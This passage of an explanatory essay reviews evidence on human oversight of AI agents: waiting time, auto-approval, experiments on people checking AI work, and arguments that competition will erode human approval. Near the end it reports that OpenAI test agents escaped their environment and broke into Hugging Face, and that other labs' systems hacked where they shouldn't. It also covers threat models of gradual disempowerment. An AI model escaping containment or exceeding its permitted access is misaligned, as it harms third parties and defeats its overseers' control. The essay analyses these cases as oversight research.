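An engineer who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing but reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it is presumably working notes and discarded drafts that nobody needs to see, but a person or program still has to choose what the engineer reads.

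### What 80% waiting means

By Amdahl's law, a session that spends 80% of its time waiting for a person would finish in a fifth of the time if the person replied instantly. This doesn't imply that Anthropic's total output would be five times as large.

Suppose an agent works for ten minutes on each instruction, and its user needs five minutes to read the result and write the next one. With one session open, the user gives four instructions an hour and is idle two-thirds of the time. With three sessions, the user is always busy and gives 12 instructions an hour, while each agent waits a third of the time. With ten sessions, the user still gives 12 an hour, so the seven extra sessions add no output, and each agent waits 80% of the time (40 minutes in every 50).

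An idle agent costs next to nothing because it uses almost no computing power. Waiting time is therefore a poor measure of lost value, and a company could reduce it by telling staff to close some sessions. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Users run out of attention. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones, like a child who treats a closed juice box as an emergency. A user with ten sessions open also has to spend time working out which request matters. Some staff have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests, or have one agent review another's output.

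Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of commits (saved changes to code) per engineer increased about 5.1 times, Financial Express reports. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times, deals closed per salesperson 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. The gains were smaller in sales and recruiting because a customer still has to agree to a deal and a candidate to a job. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern, though a fast-growing company's needs also affect how many deals and hires it makes.

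To separate the agents' effect from that of growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't yet. The adopters' code output rose sharply. But the agents weren't randomly assigned, and engineers with ambitious projects had more reason to adopt them. On several measures, which don't cover every aspect of quality, the agents' code was no more likely than human code to need correcting or deleting later.

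Besides steering agents, employees spent more time in meetings than a year earlier. The increase was 20% for the median employee and 16% for technical staff without management duties. Some of it comes from the company's growth. Meetings may also have increased because, once code takes little effort to produce, more of the remaining work is agreeing on what to make.

### From approving to watching

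The obvious way to shorten the human stage is to stop approving every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that use of full auto-approval rises with experience, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them to more than 40% among those with around 750.

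Interruptions became more common over the same range of experience. New users stopped the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from an instruction until it next stops), and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as users shifting from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching for trouble (being on the loop).

Other explanations would produce the same graphs. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning. Some may have switched off a default setting that annoyed them, as Anthropic acknowledges. Most interruptions also don't show that someone caught a mistake. About 32% supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups.

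People are also less involved in more complex work. In data from companies that build their own products on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Approval takes the most time on long tasks, but an early mistake there can also affect more of the later work.

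Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would save nearly all of that time. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in those data were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 30 seconds each, approving 1,000 actions takes more than eight hours, whereas approving only the eight irreversible ones takes four minutes. The estimate again depends on Claude's own classification, and nearly half the actions were in software, where work is unusually easy to undo. Reversible mistakes can also do harm if nobody notices them in time.

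Anthropic believes that models could already work more independently than users allow. Its evidence is that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and that they grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. This suggests that users' habits limited the agents more than ability did. But Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the length of a turn doesn't show whether the work was good. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which left the user little time to do anything else.

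Data from outside Anthropic also show light supervision on long tasks. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software analytics vendor jellyfishresearch, found little human supervision in over 80% of long-running turns, and the least supervised turns produced the most code.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang revised in September 2026, provides the best independent evidence on whether more code means more software. It covers more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Diario TI reports that successive generations of AI tools together led to 240% more commits, 80% more projects and 30% more published releases. The researchers matched developers who adopted the tools with similar ones who hadn't, rather than assigning the tools at random.

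By Amdahl's law, if AI made writing code 3.4 times faster and changed nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would mean that writing code took up about a third of the time from idea to release. The true share could easily be different, since developers may now split the same work into smaller commits. The other two-thirds would include design, testing and finding out what users want, as well as review. The study supports the idea that slow stages remain, but not that review is the slowest.

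Evidence on review itself is thinner. rikngeek, in *The 2026 Agentic Coding Report Is Out*, a newsletter, passes on figures for teams that use AI heavily. They complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that normally need a colleague's approval. Their review time is 91% higher. The last figure could mean several things:

- If reviewers spend 91% longer on each request, and there are 98% more of them, the total work of reviewing has almost quadrupled.
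- If the total hours have risen by 91%, reviewers spend about as long on each request as before.
- If it is the time between submitting a change and getting approval, there is a longer queue, but the reviewers may not be doing any more work.

In the second case, review still takes more time, but mainly because there is more to review. The figures are also second-hand, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ from other teams in other ways. These numbers are a reason to measure review, but they don't show how much it slows the average team.

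Office workers outside software report a similar burden. The Work AI Institute surveyed 6,000 people who work with computers in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Christopher's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports that they also spent over six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. If the 11 hours don't already allow for that, the real saving is under five. The institute's sponsor, Glean, sells workplace AI, and people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them. In the same survey, 75% of individuals reported being more productive, but only 13% of organisations reported significant business gains.

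### When a late answer is worth less

An insurance payment is still useful if it arrives two weeks late, but a good air combat plan can become useless while somebody reads it. The US Air Force ran three experiments on this problem in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. After the first, one of the colonels involved said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time", according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). The Air Force published more precise results for the other two.

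DASH 2, in July, tested software for choosing a weapon system to use against an already identified target. Seven teams of developers had two weeks to build their software. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working without it, with comparable accuracy. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

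That is around 300 solutions per problem. A commander who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes per problem and over eight hours for the hour's output. In practice the software has to narrow the options to a handful, so it makes most of the selection even though the commander makes the final decision.

In DASH 3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned whole operations, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

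| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best system) |

The table compares the best AI system's quality with a typical human result, so the difference between an average system and an average crew is probably smaller. The figures come from the Air Force's own publicity and describe a simulation in which organisers added the weather by hand. One officer who took part described some of the AI's plans as about "80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

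Henley's figures cover only the time spent making plans, not choosing between them, so they don't show how much faster the whole decision became. If a commander takes five minutes to choose, the total time falls from 24 minutes to under six. The whole decision is then about four times faster, although planning is at least 19 times faster. Further improvements to the planning software can save less than a minute.

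Whether those five minutes are worth spending depends on what happens during them. Suppose the commander's check raises the share of sound plans from 97% to 99%, but one target in ten moves away in the meantime. Only about 89% of the plans now succeed, so the check has made things worse. If only one target in 100 moves, 98% succeed and the check has helped. With these numbers the break-even point is about one in 50. A check of the same length could be right for an attack on a runway and wrong for one on a mobile missile launcher. (The sums count only whether a plan works, and not whether the attack should happen at all.)

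The commander can also make some decisions before a target appears, by settling which kinds of target the system may act against and in which areas. The time this takes doesn't delay the response. But the commander then decides about a type of target without seeing the particular one, and has to trust the software to recognise which targets are of that type.

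## Experiments on checking: can people judge work they could not have done

In the Air Force's exercise, three in every hundred plans from the best AI system were bad, while trained crews got about half of theirs wrong. A commander who approves the system's plans has to find the few bad ones. This may still be possible, because finding a fault takes different knowledge from writing the plan. Someone who could never have worked out the routes and timings may notice at once that the refuelling aircraft arrives after the fighters run out of fuel.

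### When checking is easier than doing

Most people take a long time to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. They don't need to know how to search for the numbers or to trust whoever found them.

Checking is this easy only when the answer comes with everything needed to judge it. If an AI estimates that a house will sell for £312,000 and gives no reasons, an estate agent can check the figure only by making their own estimate and comparing the two. The estimates are then like two votes, and the less accurate partner should usually give way. If the AI also lists the recent sales it relied on, the agent can look them up.

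Missing information is especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI models and two commercial tools review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A reader can find a wrong statement by examining it, but to notice an omission, they must know what belongs in the paper, which is close to knowing how to write it. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and tested only AI reviewers, so people might do better or worse on the same papers.

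### A supervisor out of practice

People usually learn what belongs in a piece of work by doing that kind of work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes this practice away from the people who supervise it. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic systems handled normal running and a person took over when something went wrong.

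Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may have lost the skill to run the plant. That operator takes over when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand also knew its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has had no time to do that. Bainbridge also reports a concern that supervisors at the time relied on skills from running plants by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have.

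Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's strongest objection is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking its decisions. The operator can't follow the calculations in real time and can judge only whether each decision looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to reject the computer's.

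That conclusion is too strong for cases like 83 × 97, where a weaker judge can check a result without following the steps that led to it. The conclusion fits the unexplained house price much better. Bainbridge also proposed remedies, including having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift and practice on simulators. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

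### How often people accept a wrong answer

Even when checking is easy, people often don't do it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which takes seconds to check.

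Participants who could consult an AI that sometimes gave faulty answers accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time (Orland, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*). In the third experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. That half rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% without the bonus and feedback (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Some of the problem is therefore motivation, but even the motivated group failed to reject most of the faulty advice.

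AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people received AI advice that was usually wrong and almost stopped answering "I don't know". Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer right and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this.

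These experiments measure automation bias under unusual conditions, because the researchers deliberately made the AI give wrong answers. Accepting advice from an AI that is nearly always right may be sensible. The 73% is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. That isn't enough to tell whether human review improves the result, which also depends on how many right answers people reject.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection replaced the AI's rating, correcting it if it was wrong and making it wrong if it was right, the effect on 1,000 ratings would depend on how often the AI was wrong.

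| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right ratings spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 132 | 70 | +62 |
| 18.5% | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 | −46 |
| 2% | 9 | 98 | −89 |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but becomes an accuracy bottleneck once the AI's error rate drops below about 18.5%. At an error rate of 2%, the checker would help only if it objected to fewer than one in 100 correct ratings. An organisation can avoid this loss of accuracy by treating an objection as a reason to review the rating again, which takes time but doesn't by itself make a correct rating wrong.

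### What overseeing agents may do to people

People who oversee AI agents have more to check than a single rating. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that Bainbridge's problem now applies to anyone who supervises an agent. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, judging the agent's choices and foreseeing consequences, and the agent's text arrives faster than anyone can read it. They tire of approving actions and stop paying attention to what they approve. The growing use of auto-approval in Anthropic's logs fits this, though it has other explanations.

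This position paper draws its evidence from other people's research, which varies in quality. Experiments have shown that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also relies on developers' own accounts of boredom and on a little early research, such as brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model.

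Much of this research concerns older automation or short tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, plus a good deal of theory. Months of supervising agents could plausibly make people worse at catching errors. To show this, a study would need to measure how many errors the same people catch at the start and after those months, and compare them with a group that kept doing the work itself.

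Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that approvals from tired reviewers could affect training. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, they may train agents to produce whatever is easiest to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest designing the software so that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, approve finished blocks of work instead of single steps, and leave any check that needs no judgement to a program. They suggest that employers provide breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, and use reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. They have not tested this set of measures on people who oversee agents.

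Having people record their own view before they see the AI's answer should prevent them from simply adopting that answer, but it may also make them cling to their own. The kidney specialists in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial answered first, and often kept a wrong diagnosis when GPT-5 offered the right one. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's assessment first.

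Mitchell and colleagues would also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge considered a similar idea in 1983, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, and rejected it because operators would stop trusting the system. But planted errors let an employer measure a reviewer's catch rate without waiting for a disaster. The employer would also need to count how often the reviewer objects to sound work.

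### Two AIs argue and a person decides

AI companies have reason to study checking because they train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters can't judge the hardest answers unaided. One proposal, from 2018, is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people to judge answers to questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Judges scored 60% without help, 78% after questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, and 88% after a debate. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so people with AI did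 not beat AI alone.

The judges weren't allowed to read the text, though, and may have been able to understand it. Debate mostly made up for missing information, and the experiment can't show whether it would make up for missing ability. The judges' confidence was also useful, since they were right 94% of the time on the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% sure.

Besides the AI's score when it is trying to answer correctly, another relevant comparison is the score a judge would get by always agreeing with it. Khan's single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%. Judges who reached 78% could tell good arguments from bad ones, which matters to anyone who can't assume that the AI is trying to answer correctly.

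*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without the hidden text. Across its experiments, 507 people judged arguments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

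In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve with a single adviser. Groups whose votes were weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. But each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 84.9% before reading any debate. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence of this.

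### Reviewers with an AI critic

Pointing out faults is another way to help a reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to criticize computer code. The AI critic caught many more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent around 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code.

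Contractors who started from an AI critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than the critic's. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the critic did. Both results arose because the contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. Whether the contractors and critic together did better than the critic alone therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

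People may have more to add when the work calls for interpretation. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI and human reviewers of 72 data-analysis projects found largely different problems. The AI caught coding errors and invalid methods that people missed, while people were better at judging what the statistics meant and how to improve a model. Nobody combined the two sets of reviews, so the study suggests a possible gain from teamwork but did not measure it. Litvak's result suggests that adding other AI reviewers could also provide much of that gain.

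### Research that changed nothing

Reviewers may fail because they lack time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI's answers were correct most of the time but not always, and 75% were in fact correct.

In the first study, 192 people could question the AI for as long as they liked and spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The half who also received the AI's suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

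The freelancers' answers cost $17.50 each, about $89,000 in total before bonuses, and accepting every AI answer would have scored slightly higher. Research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. In the first study, people who read arguments for both answers did better than people who didn't on the questions the AI got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

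### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Google DeepMind had more success by giving people less to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of them, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote of about five people on 80.6%.

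The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of people 71.3%. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best, which inflates the result a little, but combining the answers at a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

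They then tested different kinds of help on those 280 sentences. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. With quotations and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

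People and AI together clearly beat the AI alone here, but it took a lot of work. In the version without help, rating 280 sentences about 5.5 times each, at 25 ratings an hour, would take roughly 60 hours. That yielded about 30 more correct answers, or about one for every two hours of work.

In a later round, raters from the same pool, now with more practice, scored 82.7% on all the sentences without help. The quotations no longer improved their answers, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their answers worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as people improve. The raters had looked up facts themselves in each round, so their progress also fits Bainbridge's view that people stay good at judging work by doing it.

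### Reading the court file

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied a task where the evidence is in the documents. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant never responds, the court can rule for the company by default, but only if the paperwork meets certain requirements. Staff attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers found that 4% of 188 cases where the court had granted judgment had defects that should have prevented it.

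In a randomised experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant gave a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on, and software discarded any quotation it couldn't find in the file. Students with the assistant were 26% faster, and their average accuracy across seven requirements was 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for students without it. The assistant alone scored 92.7%. Students who used it scored higher than this overall and did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but the lead is small enough to be chance.

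Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements that each group checked were defective, so a student who approved everything unread would have scored 93.8%. The published rates for each requirement imply that students without AI caught about 67 of the 89 defects and wrongly rejected about 144 sound requirements, while students with AI caught about 75 and wrongly rejected about 76. These improvements would matter far more to a court than the averages.

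The table compares the experiments that report accuracy.

| Experiment | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 92.5% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues | 75% | 91% | 88% |
| Worledge and colleagues | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 85% |

People with AI outperformed the AI alone only in the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Worledge and colleagues, and the lead in Worledge's may be due to chance. In both, people could see quotations that software had matched to the source. Khan's judges could too, but they still scored 4.5 points below an AI that had the whole story. Recchia's participants, who could only question the AI, scored four points below it, so the table doesn't show that quotations help people catch up with the AI. Jain and colleagues' comparison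 of different kinds of help is better evidence for quotations, because search results with quotations were the only kind that made people significantly more accurate.

### Proofs that a program can check

A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but a person still has to decide whether it supports the conclusion. In mathematics, a program can also check whether the conclusion follows. Lean is a computer language for writing theorems and their proofs. Its small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether anyone could have followed it. Unlike a person's judgment, it also isn't affected by fatigue or the author's confidence.

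People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every network of a certain type, but makes a slip in the definition, so that no network fits it. Lean will accept a proof that is correct but useless, because there are no networks that could be counterexamples. Smaller slips are possible too. For counting numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what its author intended.

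Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof. But the reader must know the subject, and Bainbridge's question about where such people get their practice applies to mathematicians too.

Some recent work shows what specialists do when an AI comes up with the ideas. In November 2026 Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades, and had known since the early 1990s how to *check* a proposed tree that quickly. Checking a solution was therefore easier than finding one for more than 30 years.

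In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (November 2026) reports that Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas in their solution were "entirely generated by AI". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. They could judge a solution that their field had failed to find, which is good evidence that experts can check work they could not have done, at least when they can inspect every step.

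Lean could verify the proof once someone had translated it and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original. It can't simplify or clarify the proof, which can pass every check without anyone understanding why the method works. Another AI could draft a simpler version, but a researcher still has to understand the method to adapt it to a different problem.

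## The argument that human approval is temporary, and the reasons for keeping it

Khanna, Putterman and Song could judge a method that an AI had found and their whole field had not. People who can do this still have a useful job. But several writers on AI risk expect organisations to drop human checks even where they are useful, because organisations without them will overtake the rest. The argument has four steps:

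1. At some task, the AI alone does better than the AI with a person who must approve its decisions.
2. An organisation that removes the person therefore gains accuracy, speed or money.
3. Competition rewards those gains, so rivals have to copy them or lose ground.
4. Human approval disappears from that task, and later from others.

The AI safety researcher Christiano gave an early version of the argument that human approval is temporary in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects human reasoning to lose ground to reasoning that machines develop through trial and error. Some states may try to stop this, he writes, but they will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

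*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells a story about how human checks on AI end. At first, people at a company review the AI's work carefully. After months or years with nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to be more efficient. It then gives the AI vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose to those that don't. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and far from certain.

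The argument relies on an analogy with evolution. AI systems differ from one another, developers copy the successful ones, and some designs spread faster than others, which is all that natural selection needs. Hendrycks expects it to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those that extend their own influence at people's expense. The word doesn't imply ill will. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless as selfish, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

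Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to the whole economy. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. They add that employing people means paying minimum wages and payroll taxes, while using AI brings few such costs. They also argue that firms and workers stop investing in the skills for a task once they expect AI to take it over, so fewer people can check the AI's work.

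Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Their main worry is that people could permanently lose their influence this way, without any AI trying to seize power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stopped improving before it could do some essential part of the work, competition would favour firms that kept good people for that part.

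A 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sounds like a forecast of the same outcome. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*, he said that software is already in its centaur phase and that "the period may be very brief". In chess, a centaur is a person and an engine playing as a team. Amodei gave no date, and he also said that demand for software engineers may rise during the phase.

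Amodei drew a comparison with chess, where AI now beats people without any human help. But an engine might still play better with a human partner, and the record of correspondence chess doesn't settle whether it does.

### What the score leaves out

In laboratory studies where the AI was the stronger partner, human-AI teams did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. This is good evidence that AI does better alone on such tasks, but researchers can only make the comparison when they agree on a right answer, and much work doesn't have one.

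Although Christiano expects people to lose control, he explains why a score can mislead. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the goals people really have. For example, reducing reported crimes is not the same as preventing crime, and persuading someone is not the same as helping them find out what is true. Machines that learn by trial and error are especially good at the measurable goals, because every attempt gives them a result to learn from.

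Suppose an insurer judges its claims system by how many rejected claimants complain. The system finds that people who write poor English seldom complain, and wrongly rejects 50 of their claims. Only five of these claimants complain. An officer reverses all 50 decisions, but wrongly rejects ten claims from other people, all of whom complain. The officer has cut the number of wrong decisions from 50 to ten, but complaints have doubled, so by the insurer's measure the officer has made the system worse.

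A judge or manager can always excuse an override by saying that it served some purpose the score doesn't measure, but the bail and hiring records give reasons to doubt such claims. The claim is easier to defend when people name that purpose in advance, so that others can check whether their overrides serve it.

The claim also assumes that the AI has the information the person has. An estate agent who has walked around the house may still improve on an AI that has seen only the floor plan.

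### Errors too rare to appear in the accounts

Even where the AI is more accurate on average, removing the person may not save money. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to approve 10,000 repeat prescriptions a year, and a pharmacist's check costs £5 for each one. One prescription in 100,000 would cause an injury that costs £2 million in lifelong care, and the check catches half of these cases. For each prescription, the check therefore prevents an average loss of:

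1/100,000 × ½ × £2,000,000 = £10

The check is worth twice what it costs. But if the chain drops it, it saves £50,000 a year, and in about nine years out of ten nobody suffers such an injury, so the accounts show only the saving. This is the weakness in the reasoning of Hendrycks's imagined company, which removes its checks after a long time without corrections. Even 10,000 decisions without a disaster can't rule out a rate of three in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

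A competitor that drops the check will therefore look better run for years, and may take over the careful chain before one of its own errors seriously harms a patient. The chain may also not bear the full cost of its errors. If its contracts cap what it owes an injured patient at £500,000, the check saves the chain only £2.50 per prescription. Dropping the check then makes money for the chain on average, and patients or the public pay the rest of the cost of injuries.

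*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, describes this problem in American liability law. Companies that create AI products use contracts to limit their liability for the harm those products cause, so victims are less likely to recover their losses. The article proposes moving liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it, whose choices shape the product. A company that had to pay in full for the harm its products caused would have a reason to keep a useful check, whatever its competitors did.

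Whether the check is worth its cost also depends on what share of dangerous prescriptions the pharmacist catches. A pharmacist who catches only one in ten, perhaps because thousands of sound prescriptions have dulled their attention, saves £2 for each £5 spent. The chain should then replace the check with a better one, even if it is fully liable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A recent case shows how poorly average skill can predict rare, serious failures. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. California sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

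California also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

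The agents could break in because they were good at finding security flaws. A test of that ability scores agents on how many flaws they find, and need not measure whether they leave other people's computers alone. A company that removed its human security experts once the agents outscored them would have learned nothing about this risk.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own technical account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and getting out of their test environments. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important, according to NPR. If the warnings came weeks before the breach, people had time to act, and a slow human response wasn't the main problem.

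The case gives less support to having people approve every action. At one action a minute each, 700 agents would take about 2.5 million actions in two and a half days, far too many for people to read. Agents that can get out of a test environment might also get around an approval step that runs on the same computers. OpenAI needed stronger barriers, and someone who took the warnings seriously and had the authority to stop the tests.

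### Who else has to keep the person

About a month after the break-in, OpenAI said that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" its most advanced models because of cybersecurity risks, according to MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026). So a company in a very competitive industry can slow down, at least for a while. OpenAI also kept its place at the front, and by November its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two top models on Epoch AI's index. But a company can accept a temporary slowdown after an embarrassing incident much more easily than a permanent disadvantage that its rivals don't share.

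An example with two invented insurers illustrates when competition would end human approval. Each insurer decides whether to keep its human reviewers, and the table lists their yearly profits in millions of pounds.

| | Insurer B keeps reviewers | Insurer B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A keeps reviewers | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| Insurer A drops them | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

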